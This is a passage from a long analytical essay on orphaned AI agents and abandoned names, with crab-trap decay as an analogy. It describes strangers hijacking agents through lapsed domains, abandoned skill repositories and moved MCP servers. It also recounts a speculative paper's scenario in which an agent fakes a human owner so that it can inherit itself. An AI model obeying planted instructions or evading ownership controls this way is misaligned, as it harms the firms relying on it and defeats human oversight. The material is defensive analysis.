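Microsoft (2026) says administrators need to find out quickly who is responsible for an agent, and the Entra directory serves as a registry for this purpose. According to Microsoft, anyone with an Entra account in the organisation can look up an agent's status, sponsors, permissions and sign-in history. Administrators can disable a single agent, every agent made from the same template (a "blueprint"), or all agents in the organisation.

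Microsoft warns that blocking every agent may break services and push teams towards other kinds of account that are harder to monitor. Some blueprints serve several organisations. Disabling one of these can make agents fail at other companies, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. An administrator who wants to stop one orphaned agent therefore needs to know exactly which agent it is.

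The registry can only help with agents that are in it. Since July 2026, every new agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio has needed an Agent ID, according to Simform, a consultancy that helps firms build agents on Microsoft's cloud. Older agents can keep their previous registrations, and another Microsoft tool doesn't use Agent IDs at all. The invoice agent, which runs on a rented computer with its own key, would appear in the registry only if somebody had registered it.

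Even a complete registry would not guarantee that sponsors know their agents. Simform cites a Microsoft figure of nearly 40 million registered agents at tens of thousands of companies, an average of roughly 400 to 4,000 per company. Microsoft tells customers that they can't look after agents like pets because "they're more like a school of fish", and recommends automating the work. That advice is realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with expecting a sponsor to understand what each agent is for.

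### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's accounts of what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves are hard to reconcile. Microsoft says in its overview of agent governance that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. But in its instructions for Lifecycle Workflows, the routines that Entra runs when employees join, move or leave, it lists the transfer among the tasks that an administrator can select when building a workflow, which suggests that an administrator has to set it up.

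According to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, that task finds every agent the employee sponsors and replaces the employee with their manager as sponsor. It works only if the directory lists a manager for the employee. Microsoft also offers a ready-made workflow that makes the transfer and emails the manager and any co-sponsors. By default, the workflow runs on the employee's leaving date, which leaves little time for a handover. It is available only to customers with a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents.

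Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* may reconcile these accounts. It warns that without the workflows, a departing sponsor's agents transfer "silently", which suggests that the transfer always happens and only the notice needs setting up. Simform reads the documentation differently. In its example, a finance manager resigns from a firm that has no such workflow, and her agent keeps running with her as its sponsor. A firm could find out which is right by closing a test account that sponsors a harmless agent.

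Suppose the firm had registered the invoice agent with the analyst as its sponsor. If sponsorship passes to the manager and an email tells the manager about the transfer, the manager may ask what the agent does. If sponsorship stays with the analyst, the agent is an orphan, but the firm can find it by searching for sponsors who have left. A silent transfer leaves the agent just as orphaned but much harder to find, because the registry then lists a current employee who has never heard of the agent as its sponsor.

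An end date would help in all three cases. Firms can grant agents permissions in bundles called access packages, which can be set to expire. According to Microsoft's overview, the sponsor gets a warning as the date approaches and can request an extension, but the agent loses the access if the sponsor does nothing. A manager who ignored an unfamiliar warning would therefore end the agent's access to whatever the package covered. The agent can also request a package for itself, so this safeguard depends on the firm requiring a person to approve such requests.

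Microsoft is adding more checks of this kind. In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that they still had to review their agents periodically by hand. Entra Diff's log also lists policies, still in preview, that require regular reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors.

### Agents with an owner and an heir

A firm's agent has a manager who can inherit it and an administrator who can disable it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, by Hu and Fangting, considers agents on blockchains, which may have neither. The owner controls such an agent with a private key. The owner may die or lose the key, or may be an online collective whose members have stopped voting. The blockchain does not record these events, and no operator has the power to step in. In 2016, Ethereum users had to make a disputed change to the entire network to halt one rogue program.

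Hu and Fangting see three possible responses to ownerless agents. People could terminate them, but the system has no off switch. People could let the agents act for themselves, but then nobody would be responsible for any harm they cause. Or people could make sure that somebody always inherits them. The paper's imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, takes the third approach by requiring every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

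The standard also covers the death of an owner. Once a registry accepts proof of death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, people whose identities the system has verified vote on a new owner. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.

Hu and Fangting then argue against their own proposal, using language models to help argue both sides. Someone could forge proof of death to take a living owner's agents, or hide a death to keep collecting an agent's earnings. Worse, a valuable agent that changes hands when its owner dies gives people a motive for murder. The defending side responds by requiring several independent witnesses and a waiting period in which the supposedly dead owner can object.

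The last attack is the hardest to counter because the agent follows all the rules. It hires people to pass identity checks on behalf of an owner who doesn't exist, then names that invented person as its heir. When the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, and the registry shows a verified human owner. Stricter checks would help only until an agent found a way to pass them. Hu and Fangting also concede that compliance would be voluntary, so an agent could ignore the standard.

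The paper is speculative design and doesn't report any agent that has faked an owner. It may also overstate how hard these agents are to stop. Hu and Fangting themselves mention that websites could delist a troublesome agent, issuers of digital currency could freeze its funds, and data suppliers could refuse to serve it. Much like the invoice agent's mail service, those companies can't delete the agent, but they can greatly limit what it can do.

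The objection about fake owners also applies to ordinary firms, where a fake owner can arise without a cunning agent. If a firm transfers an agent to a new sponsor without telling them, the rule is satisfied even though the sponsor doesn't know the agent exists. Firms will usually name someone if required to, but the name is of little use unless that person has agreed to take the agent on.

The paper leaves open whether an heir may refuse an agent, and what should happen to one that nobody wants. If agents expire, a firm can simply let an unwanted one lapse. Wildlife law suggests another option, which is that whoever captures an ownerless agent becomes its owner. Hu and Fangting predict that bounty hunters would then go after such agents, much as Oregon's permit holders go after lost crab pots.

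### What decay still needs people for

Ownership still matters when traps and agents have built-in decay, because someone has to install it. Escape cord frees crabs even from a pot whose owner is unknown or dead, but only if a crabber fitted the cord, and the Washington surveys found many traps without any. The state can punish a crabber for leaving it out only if it can connect the pot with a person. An expiry date likewise protects nobody until someone sets it, and a firm that doesn't know who builds its agents can't make sure those people set one.

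Someone also has to choose a suitable period, and only a person who knows what the agent is for can foresee whether a given period would disable it too early. Entra Diff's log describes a preview policy that warns an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. That policy would disable the finance team's quarterly reporting agent about a day before each report was due.

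That person might not be able to fix it. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records a September change to Microsoft's documentation, under which sponsors can disable an agent but can't switch it back on. Only an owner or administrator can do that, and since owners are optional, the finance team might spend the day of its deadline looking for an administrator. The restriction sensibly stops sponsors from casually reversing a shutdown that somebody else made for good reason, but it also makes a badly chosen expiry period more disruptive.

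Other people may depend on an agent without being responsible for it, as a second department might depend on the reply-chaser. Nobody depends on a lost crab pot in this way. If the reply-chaser lapses because the analyst has left, someone has to warn that department and decide whether the department should take it over. Oregon's hardship exemptions deal with a similar problem by giving extra time to crabbers who can't collect their gear. The grace periods in the lifecycle policies Microsoft is previewing could give an agent's users extra time too, provided the warning reaches one of them.

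Finally, expiry doesn't settle who must put things right. A pot with an open panel is still on the seabed, and somebody has to remove it. If the invoice agent's access lapses in June, suppliers it wrongly accused in May may already have withheld deliveries or changed invoices that were correct. The firm will still have to give them an explanation.

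## Reuse of abandoned names, accounts and agents

A derelict trap whose escape cord has rotted may still snag a net or entangle a passing animal, but nobody can use it to deceive anyone, because nobody relies on it. Software may still rely on a web address after it lapses. If a stranger registers the address that receives the invoice agent's weekly results, the agent will keep sending them there. Storage names and online accounts carry the same risk, and a stranger can sometimes restart an abandoned agent itself.

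### Who still asks for deleted files

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out file stores called buckets. A bucket's name forms part of the web address where programs find its files. When a customer deletes a bucket, any other customer can normally create a new one with the same name.

In November 2024, the security firm watchTowr began looking for programs that still depended on deleted buckets. Its report *8 Million Requests Later* (February 2025) describes how its researchers searched software, documentation and installation instructions for references to these buckets, concentrating on governments, large companies and major open-source projects. They registered about 150 of the names in the ordinary way and logged the requests for two months. Storage and logging cost a little over $400, or less than $3 a name.

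The names received more than 8 million requests, over 50,000 each on average. Programs requested software updates, ready-to-run applications, images of whole virtual computers, and templates for setting up cloud systems, and security appliances requested their own settings. The requests came from government networks in the United States, Britain, Australia and several other countries, and from military networks, banks and universities. Some seemed to come from servers that process card payments for a major payment company. watchTowr identified these organisations by looking up network addresses, so it rarely knew which person or machine had made a request.

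Some of the requests came from software that its users had probably forgotten. Houseparty, a social network, stopped working in 2021, but its old bucket still received requests from almost 3,000 network addresses. Another bucket had held releases of Emscripten, a programming tool. Emscripten's developers removed the bucket from their documentation in March 2015, but programs or people were still requesting the files more than nine years later.

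The 8 million requests can't be treated as a count of potential victims, because one program can request the same file thousands of times. Tools that assemble software made more than a million of the requests. Some programs would also have rejected a stranger's files. For example, an antivirus company's Linux software looked for updates in one of the buckets, but its update tools accept only files with a valid digital signature. watchTowr never sent anyone a harmful file, so it can't say how many programs would have run one. It also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells a service that finds weaknesses like these. Still, the study shows that an outsider with a few hundred dollars could have answered requests from programs inside sensitive networks, and watchTowr found at least one published script that would have used the response without checking it.

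### Amazon's reply and its naming rules

SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms* reports AWS's statement that its services were working as expected and that the problem arose because customers had deleted buckets that other companies' software still used. AWS blocked anyone from re-creating the bucket names in the study and said watchTowr had not told it about the research beforehand.

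AWS also pointed to an ownership check it has offered since 2020. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* explains that a program can include the expected owner's 12-digit account number in its request. If a different account owns the bucket, AWS refuses the request.

The check would stop a stranger who re-registered a name, but only in programs that use the check. The programmer has to know the owner's account number and write it into the software, and nobody will do that for unmaintained software. A person who clicks a link in an old manual doesn't send an account number either. AWS's customers did delete the buckets, as AWS says, but the people at risk were mostly users of other software who had no say in the deletion.

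In The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, watchTowr's chief executive, Benjamin Harris, argues that AWS should stop people from registering bucket names that someone has used before. He concedes that this could make buckets less convenient, for instance when a customer wants to move one between accounts.

AWS has since partly addressed this problem. On 12 March 2026, it announced that customers could create buckets with names reserved for their account, which end with the account number and the bucket's region (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, no other account can ever re-create a bucket with one of these names, and a firm can require its employees to use them.

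But the new names are optional. Bucket names still go into the shared pool by default, and anyone can take one once its owner deletes the bucket. According to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*, customers can't rename existing buckets to move them to the new system. A firm would have to create a new bucket and point all its programs to it. If it then deleted the old bucket while anything still referred to it by name, someone else could take that name and receive the requests.

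### Why the lapse itself does harm

Unlike an expired credential, which no one can use, a lapsed name is available to anyone, and programs that trusted its old owner will trust the next one. Deleting the unused buckets behind watchTowr's 150 names therefore made things worse, even though it looks like good housekeeping. If the former owners had left the buckets alone, programs would have kept receiving files that were out of date but came from the right people.

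Owners rent web addresses for a fixed period and lose them unless they renew. The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026) reports figures from Infoblox, a security company, showing that people re-registered about 65,000 expired addresses a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. Some buyers are investors hoping to resell the addresses, and some are security teams trying to keep them out of the wrong hands. But whoever buys an address may receive its old visitors, its good reputation and email meant for the previous owner.

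Criminals have re-registered lapsed addresses to steal from people who had never heard of them. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a web analytics service that closed in 2014. Someone later re-registered its address and used it to send more than 40 online shops code that stole card details. The shops' pages were still loading code from that address long after the service closed.

Before the wholesale firm gives up the address that receives the agent's results, it therefore needs to find everything that still refers to it:

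- the settings of the invoice agent and the reply-chaser, including any backup copies
- other programs that read from the address or send data to it
- accounts that use an email address there for signing in or resetting a password
- lists of trusted addresses on login servers and firewalls
- links in public documents, software catalogues and programs that other people have installed

The firm can correct its own settings and accounts, but not a link that a stranger has copied into another program. If it suspects such links exist, it should keep renting the address and remove what is there.

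The firm could also use watchTowr's method and log any requests that still arrive at the empty address, which would show that it is still in use. Two months of logs might miss the finance team's quarterly reporting agent. A dormant agent is harder to catch, because it sends no requests until somebody starts it. An empty log therefore doesn't prove that the firm can safely give up the address.

### Agents that read from lapsed addresses

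An AI agent may treat sentences on a web page as instructions, whereas an ordinary program usually treats the page as data. A stranger who controls the page can therefore try to redirect the agent's work. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test in which AIR Security ran about 2,000 searches of the kind that AI assistants make, examined some 6,500 websites, and found 36 addresses that still appeared in search results although nobody owned them any more.

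That is about one site in 180, and AIR Security offered no evidence of mass attacks through such addresses. The possible damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises what it reads might give a wrong answer, while one that can run commands might run commands written by a stranger.

Agents also take tools and instructions from public catalogues. A common format is the skill, a package of written instructions and sometimes code that adds an ability to an agent. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and found 121 that depended on seven abandoned projects on GitHub. A stranger could have registered the old account names and re-created the projects. The median number of downloads for these skills was 25, and the most popular had 2,032. Holzbauer and colleagues tested only projects that at least five GitHub users had starred,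 so they may have missed others. They registered and kept the vulnerable account names so that nobody else could take them.

The same weakness affects the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined 1,379 broken links to MCP servers, the programs that provide those tools. Of these, 212 (15%) led to a GitHub account name that anyone could register.

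A tool can also move while its catalogue entry stays the same. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 4.2% of servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry had switched to a different host. Agents that already used those servers got no notice through the protocol. Many of the moves may have been routine changes of hosting company, but an agent couldn't tell them from a takeover.

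Some instructions point to addresses that their writers never controlled, such as the placeholders Ahmed (2026) reports on in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*. Those names had not lapsed, so better expiry rules wouldn't help. The writers of the skills would have to choose safer placeholders.

### Taking over an agent's accounts

The email address used to open an account can be as important as the address an agent reads from. Suppose the analyst opened the account for the invoice agent's rented computer with an email address at a domain that the firm used for a trial project and later dropped. Whoever registers the domain next can receive email sent to the old address, including a link to reset the account's password. If the hosting company asks for no other proof of identity, that person can use the link to take control of the computer and any working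 keys on it.

The risk arises when a domain lapses while accounts still depend on it. The firm should therefore close those accounts, or move them to another email address, while it still controls the domain. The analyst's ordinary work email doesn't create this risk as long as the firm keeps its main domain, because closing one mailbox doesn't let outsiders receive its mail.

### Restarting an agent without owning it

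About a quarter of the dormant agents in the Arrakis study would start when they received an unsigned message from outside, so a stranger may be able to make one act without taking over its account or holding its keys. The sender can choose when the agent runs and may be able to influence what it does.

If the agent's credentials have expired, it can do much less after it is reactivated. But Pogorelec reports that some agents in the study could pass tasks to other agents, which used their own credentials. A reactivated agent with no valid key for the orders database might still get information from it through an agent that had one. The second agent would need to check whether the first was still allowed to make the request.

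A frozen self-funding agent of the kind Hu and Fangting describe needs only money to restart. It then resumes with whatever goals and accounts it had before, and the person who sent the money gains no ownership or control of it.

The longer an agent has been frozen or dormant, the more likely it is that something it trusts has changed hands. A web address may have lapsed and a tool may have a new owner, while the agent still trusts both. Anyone reviving an old agent should check these dependencies before restoring its money or credentials.

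### Checking a name once, for a while, or every time

Systems that check the ownership of a web address at different times offer one way to compare the remedies. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) measured how often a link to a web address survived after the person who created the link had lost the address. The paper covers web certificates, Maven Central (a public library of Java software) and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links readable names to cryptocurrency wallets. ENS has an older method that records the link permanently and a newer one that checks it each time somebody uses it.

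| System | When it checks who controls the address | Links that outlived their owner's control |
|---|---|---|
| **ENS, older method** | Once, when the owner creates the link | 24% |
| **Maven Central** | Once, when the publisher registers | 15% |
| **Web certificates** | When an issuer grants a certificate with an end date | 2.7% |
| **ENS, newer method** | At every use | None, by design |

The samples differ too much for an exact comparison. Maven Central's links had built up over about 20 years, while the certificates came from a roughly six-month study of newly registered addresses. But the pattern arises because permanent links stay valid after their owners lose the addresses, so they accumulate, whereas certificates expire. More than 10,000 links made with the newer ENS method had stopped working because they lost the record that supported them. They would have remained valid under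 the older method.

Certificates expire automatically, but those for lapsed addresses typically stayed valid for another 75 days, and issuers revoked only 4.3% of them early. About 7,300 were still in use on servers after somebody else had registered the address. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues expect the planned 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes to cut the typical 75 days roughly in half.

### Four remedies against takeover

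Built-in decay has to start automatically, stop only for real maintenance, remove the ability to do harm, and leave nothing a stranger can take over. Common defenses against takeover mostly help with the last two conditions.

| Remedy | Which part of the test it meets | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Never reissuing a name** | Leaves no name for a stranger to take over | The agent and any working credentials |
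| **A waiting period** | Keeps strangers out, but only until it ends | Programs that still use the name afterwards |
| **Signed content** | Leaves a stranger unable to pass off new files as the old owner's, if programs check signatures | Data that programs send to the address |
| **Deleting credentials with the service** | Removes the agent's power to use its old access | Other people's programs that still trust the name |

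None of these ensures that only real maintenance postpones decay. A firm can keep a name for years through automatic payments without anyone looking at the agent that uses it. Deleting credentials meets the condition that decay must start by itself, but only if an expiry date triggers the deletion. Otherwise somebody has to remember to do it.

Permanently retiring names works better for storage buckets than for web addresses. AWS can put an account number in a bucket name, which leaves plenty of names for everyone else. People want short, memorable web addresses, and at the pace of early 2026 a ban on reuse would withdraw almost 24 million of them a year. GitHub retires only the names of projects that pass a certain number of downloads. This rule did not protect the seven projects that Holzbauer and colleagues found vulnerable.

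Waiting periods before an abandoned name can be reused vary widely. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues say a .com or similar address is usually released about 80 days after it expires. AWS says a deleted bucket name often becomes available within a few hours, though it can take up to three days. AWS's systems need that time to register the deletion, and the delay isn't meant to protect anyone.

A longer wait helps people who are paying attention. Their programs get errors while nobody else controls the name, so they have time to renew it or correct the link. An orphaned agent gets the same errors, but nobody reads them, and it may still be using the name when the wait ends. Requests for Emscripten were still arriving nine years after its developers removed the link, which suggests that no practical waiting period would be long enough for every such program to stop using the name.

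A publisher can sign each file with a private key, and programs can reject files without a valid signature. A stranger who takes over the old address then can't supply an update that those programs will accept. This worked for the antivirus software in watchTowr's study. But another common update tool checked a program's signature but not the notice announcing it, so a false notice could have persuaded a user to install something else by hand.

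Signatures also don't protect the results that the invoice agent sends to the firm's web address. A new owner of the address could read them without supplying any files. The agent would need to check who owns the address before sending, or encrypt the results with a key that only the firm can use.

For skills and tools, Holzbauer and colleagues recommend copies that can't change after publication. A catalogue could store its own copy, as the skill marketplace ClawHub does, so that a stranger who took over the original project couldn't alter it. Fixed copies work less well for an agent that searches the open web, because the agent needs current pages and most page owners don't sign what they write. AIR Security advises firms to check web content before it reaches the agent and not to treat a high search ranking as proof of safety.

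Deleting an agent's credentials protects against a revived agent, whatever happens to its names. When the firm shuts down the invoice agent, it should revoke the agent's keys with the companies that issued them and delete every stored copy it can find. Copies can turn up in unexpected places. Holzbauer and colleagues, for example, found 12 working credentials inside published skills. The firm can then keep the old web address to protect programs it doesn't control.

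### Refitted traps and adopted projects

People also reuse abandoned things for good reasons. A crew that keeps a derelict trap under Oregon's permit scheme can mend it, fit new escape cord and attach a buoy with its own mark. The trap then catches crabs for its new owner, and nobody mistakes it for the old owner's gear.

If someone takes over an abandoned software project and keeps its name, the project's users may automatically install whatever the new maintainer publishes. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues cite a case in which somebody bought a company that made add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites, and released new versions with a hidden way in. The add-ons had more than 20,000 active installations. A ban on re-registering lapsed names wouldn't have helped, because the buyer acquired the add-ons through a sale.

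Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a new maintainer has adopted an abandoned name or an attacker has taken it over. On Maven Central, publishers released new versions under 547 names after the matching web addresses had lapsed. For 214 of them, publishing continued after somebody had re-registered the address. The original developers may still have been publishing, or a new maintainer or an attacker may have replaced them. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues say they would need to compare the packages' contents and signing keys to find out.

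Returning a name to its rightful owner also requires care. watchTowr gave a few buckets back to companies it already knew. For the others, it would have had to work out who in a large organisation should receive them, so it transferred them to AWS, which prevented their reuse.

A safer way to adopt a public project is to copy it under a new name, much as a crabber has to put a new mark on a recovered trap. Users can then decide whether to switch, so the new maintainer has to earn their trust. But an orphaned agent has nobody to switch it to the copy, so it stays on the old version and never gets security fixes.

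Adopting an abandoned agent is easier inside a firm, because the firm can issue new credentials and contact the people affected. If an accounts clerk wants to revive the invoice agent, the firm can delete the agent's old keys, check every address it uses and give it a new key with an expiry date. The clerk should also test the agent on a copy of the current orders before letting it email any suppliers.

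## What expiry costs and who pays

Escape cord is cheap, since each pot needs only a short length of cotton. Crabbers lose more when the cord breaks on a pot they are still using. Redekopp and colleagues put the worst-case loss for a commercial pot at 40 legal crabs, which would have sold for $144 at 1.8 pounds each and the 2006 price of $2 a pound. The crabber loses that money, but the crabs are still alive and another boat may catch them, so the fishery as a whole loses less.

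According to Maryland Sea Grant's *Biodegradable Materials May Take the Scare Out of Ghost Fishing* (2012), the degradable plastic panel that researchers tested in Chesapeake Bay would cost about $1, compared with 15 to 20 cents for an ordinary escape ring. The difference might add up to hundreds of dollars a year for each captain. Scientists disagreed about how much the panels would help, since their estimates of the catch in a lost pot ranged from about 20 to about 50 crabs a year. Maryland's blue crab manager had no plans to require the panels and thought protecting female crabs would do more for the fishery.

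### Cord or removal

Someone can still retrieve a lost trap that has no cord. The researchers who followed 24 traps in Washington for a year estimated in 2011 that removing a lost trap cost $93 to $193. The crabs this saved were worth $37 to $61 to fishers, depending on what it cost to catch them. Each dollar spent on removal therefore returned between 19 and 66 cents. The researchers thought removal might still be worthwhile where lost traps lay close together, or for ecological reasons.

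Their figures also give a rough value for the cord. They valued the crabs lost each year at $744,296, which is $4.16 per legal male or the equivalent in other crabs. By the earlier estimate, the cord saves about 40 crabs per lost trap, worth up to $166. The true value is probably lower, because some would be females or undersized males. Even so, the cotton cord prevents most of the loss that a removal crew would charge $93 or more to deal with later.

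### Why removal paid in Chesapeake Bay

In *The Dilemma of Derelict Gear*, Scheld, Bilkovic and Havens (2016) found much more favourable results for removal. Between 2008 and 2014, Virginia paid commercial crabbers to find derelict pots with sonar and pull them up during the closed winter seasons. The crabbers removed 34,408 pots for $4.2 million, or $122 each. Scheld and colleagues estimated that this added 13,504 tonnes to the harvest, worth $21.3 million, or about $619 per pot removed.

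The cost per pot is within the Washington range, so cheap removal doesn't explain the difference. The benefit is at least ten times as large because Scheld and colleagues counted the crabs that lost traps draw away from working ones, whereas the Washington researchers counted the crabs that lost traps kill. Blue crabs approach pots for shelter even when there is no bait, so derelict pots reduce crabbers' catch even when they don't kill the crabs.

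If Virginia had counted only the crabs caught in derelict traps, its programme would have looked like a waste of money. Chesapeake Bay Program's *Discarded, derelict fishing traps harm blue crabs, watermen in Chesapeake Bay* estimates that these traps catch up to 913,000 crabs a year, worth $304,000. Over six years, that comes to $1.8 million, less than half of what the programme cost, and the crews reduced the number of derelict pots by only about 9%.

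A 27% larger harvest is a surprising result from a 9% reduction. Scheld and colleagues compared harvests in 54 fishing areas, 12 of which had no removals, and used a model to estimate what crabbers would have caught without the removals. Crab numbers rose in the same years, reaching 160% above their 2008 level by 2012, so the model had to separate that growth from the effect of the removals. The researchers accept that they can't completely rule out other causes.

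A field experiment in Virginia's Mobjack Bay supports the idea that derelict pots compete with working ones in summer. Working pots near unbaited derelict ones caught about 3.9 legal crabs a day, compared with 6.0 for pots with none nearby. In autumn there was hardly any difference. Removing derelict pots had a smaller effect in Maryland than in Virginia.

Scheld and colleagues estimate that crews could have achieved about 60% of the gain with a tenth of the removals by working only at the ten most heavily fished sites. The Washington researchers also advise focusing on dense areas, so the two studies conflict less than their totals suggest.

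Escape cord provides only part of this benefit. A trap with an open panel still offers shelter on the seabed, and Scheld and colleagues expect degradable panels to reduce the competition without ending it. Ending it requires hauling up the trap. In Virginia, taxpayers paid crabbers to do this through federal disaster relief, and the crabbers then caught more crabs.

### Why crabbers prefer thick cord

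A crabber pays for every cord that breaks early but receives only a small share of the crabs that cord saves. Scheld and colleagues list an annual loss rate of 11% for Dungeness crab pots. At that rate, fitting cord to a pot saves the fishery up to

0.11 × $166 ≈ $18 a year.

If an early break costs $144, the cord is worth having as long as it breaks early less than about once in eight years. But if 100 crabbers share the catch equally, the one who fitted the cord gets back only 18 cents of the $18 it saves each year, and one early break in 800 years would cancel that out. This crabber does better with a cord that never breaks in use, which means the thickest legal cord or, if nobody checks, an illegal one.

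A lost trap costs between $60 and $600 to replace, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program. That gives crabbers good reason not to lose one, but no reason to make sure a trap becomes harmless if it is lost.

The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *King and Tanner Crab Proposals* includes a request from the Golden King Crab Harvesters Association to use thicker twine in the Aleutian Islands, 90-thread where the limit was 30-thread. Crews there fish in deep water with strong currents, and the association complained that pots "routinely blow open" before anyone lifts them. It answered "No one" under the heading "Who is likely to suffer?"

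The state had sent observers out on the boats, so it could check the complaint. Gaeuman (2011), in *Biodegradable Twine Report to the Alaska Board of Fisheries*, set aside one doubtful batch of records and found broken twine on 1.5% of the pots that crews hauled within 30 days. Pots with broken twine held an average of 11.6 legal crabs, against 25.9 in the others. The loss was therefore about

0.015 × (25.9 − 11.6) / 25.9 ≈ 0.8% of the catch.

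The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Staff Comments on Statewide King and Tanner Crab Regulatory Proposals* (2011) cited this small loss and opposed the change to thicker twine, because lost pots would keep catching crab for longer.

That figure leaves out pots that stayed down for 30 days or more, which made up between a quarter and a third of those observed in the western Aleutians. In the 2008/09 season, 14.9% of these pots had broken twine. Pots with broken twine in that fishery caught an average of 8.9 crabs, compared with 25.0 for the others, so the loss by the same calculation was nearly 10%. The association had a valid grievance, but its members had partly caused the problem. After a quota system ended the race for crab in 2005, crews in the west roughly doubled the average time they left pots in the water, from 12 days to 23.

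Gaeuman also compared 30-thread and 96-thread twine on the same strings of pots. After 30 days in the water, the thinner twine had an estimated 13% chance of failing when the crew hauled the pot, and the thicker twine less than 1%. Gaeuman argues that crews can avoid much of the lost catch by replacing twine routinely and hauling pots sooner. That takes crews time, but thicker twine would have harmed the crabs in lost pots and whoever might have caught them later. Alaska Board of Fisheries' *King and Tanner Crab, and Supplemental Issues* (2011) records that the board compromised by allowing 60-thread twine.

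Some crabbers want stricter rules than the law requires. At the same meeting, the board rejected a Norton Sound crabber's proposal to ban cotton there and require galvanic releases. The crabber had four-year-old winter pots with the original thread still on them, and said that moving ice sometimes carried off 100 pots in a year. The proposal listed "the crabs caught in phantom crab pots" as its beneficiaries.

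Surveys suggest that this kind of goodwill has limits. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science's *VIMS survey reveals crabbers’ preferences for managing derelict gear* describes a survey of 430 crabbers about ways to reduce the harm from derelict pots. Without compensation, they would accept only recycling old pots on land and teaching boaters to avoid buoys, neither of which would change how anyone fishes. For the other measures, they would want incentives, preferably cash and permission to use more pots. In Norway, 74% of fishers agreed that biodegradable gear would be good for the environment, but many feared it would catch less, according to Science Norway's *Ghost fishing*.

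### Do permanent keys persist for the same reason?

The analyst who built the wholesale firm's invoice agent faced a similar choice. A key that expired every 90 days might stop the agent while the analyst was on holiday, and the analyst would get the blame. If a permanent key still worked after the analyst left the job, the harm would fall on the firm and its suppliers. The analyst therefore had a reason to choose a permanent key, much as a crabber has a reason to choose thick cord.

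That is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for crabbers. Arrakis counted permanent keys in its customers' systems but did not report why the firms had them. Defaults like the one in Salesforce's command-line program could explain many of them, since a developer can end up with a permanent token without having thought about it. Some older programs may also have no way to renew a token.

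If defaults are the main cause of permanent keys, a provider could get rid of most of them by changing the default, and few developers would object. If developers mainly want to avoid outages, many would pick the longest lifetime on offer, as the Aleutian crews tried to do. Zendesk could get evidence on which explanation is right by counting how many developers extend their refresh tokens from the default 30 days to the maximum of 90.

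A firm can also correct the incentive more easily than a fishery can. It employs the person who sets the end date, so it can insist on shorter lifetimes, and it has a motive to do so because it bears much of the damage itself. It has less reason to protect outsiders such as the suppliers who receive false complaints, and they have no say in how long the agent's key lasts.

### Outages and renewal work

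A crabber bears the loss when a cord breaks early, but when a certificate expires on a service that people still use, much of the loss falls on customers who had no part in the mistake. Lucidworks' *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption* (2026) describes how an expired certificate at the search software company stopped its systems from taking in usage data from clients' systems for 65 minutes on 27 July 2026. Staff fixed the fault by installing new certificates, but nobody could recover the data, so the clients' analytics may have a permanent gap.

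Some websites at George Mason University in Virginia were unreachable for more than two hours one morning in July 2021. The university's *Security Certificate Issue* (2021) traces the outage to an expired certificate belonging to its firewall supplier. The university had no certificate of its own to renew. The supplier switched the sites to a certificate that renews automatically.

Renewing a certificate on time doesn't always prevent an outage, because the new certificate also has to reach every system that uses it. In September 2025, Zendesk customers saw an error message about an expired or invalid certificate, even though the company had renewed it in an older system before the deadline, because it had not been synchronised properly (Zendesk, *Service Incident September 22 2025*, 2025).

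Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether expiry caused an outage. Some Outlook users lost access to Microsoft 365 on 31 August 2026, and Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) attributed this to a forgotten renewal. Microsoft had confirmed an outage, but the article based its explanation on the error messages that users saw.

Renewal work is less visible than an outage, and firms rarely publish how much time and money it takes. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea. CESNET, which operates the Czech academic network, told administrators in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) to replace every server certificate that one of its services had issued between 27 March and 20 July. The issuer, HARICA, had broken its own rules and was going to revoke them all on 25 July. Some administrators had already replaced certificates because of an earlier incident and had to do it again.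 Replacing a revoked certificate takes the same work as replacing an expired one, and the incident shows why CESNET urged administrators to automate it.

Expiring too early can cause outages, and expiring too late can leave old keys working. Both can hurt outsiders, and a software company that ignored its customers' losses would be careless about both, so it is hard to say whether such companies would choose lifetimes that are too long or too short. In crab fishing, the bias is clearly towards thick cord, which takes longer to rot.

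### People who rely on an orphaned agent

Some orphaned agents are useful. In another invented case, a volunteer at a village library builds an agent that answers phone calls about bus times, mostly from people who can't use the bus company's website. The volunteer dies, and nobody else at the library knows how the agent works. It gives correct times for another year because the company still publishes its timetable in the same format. Then the agent's key expires, and callers hear nothing.

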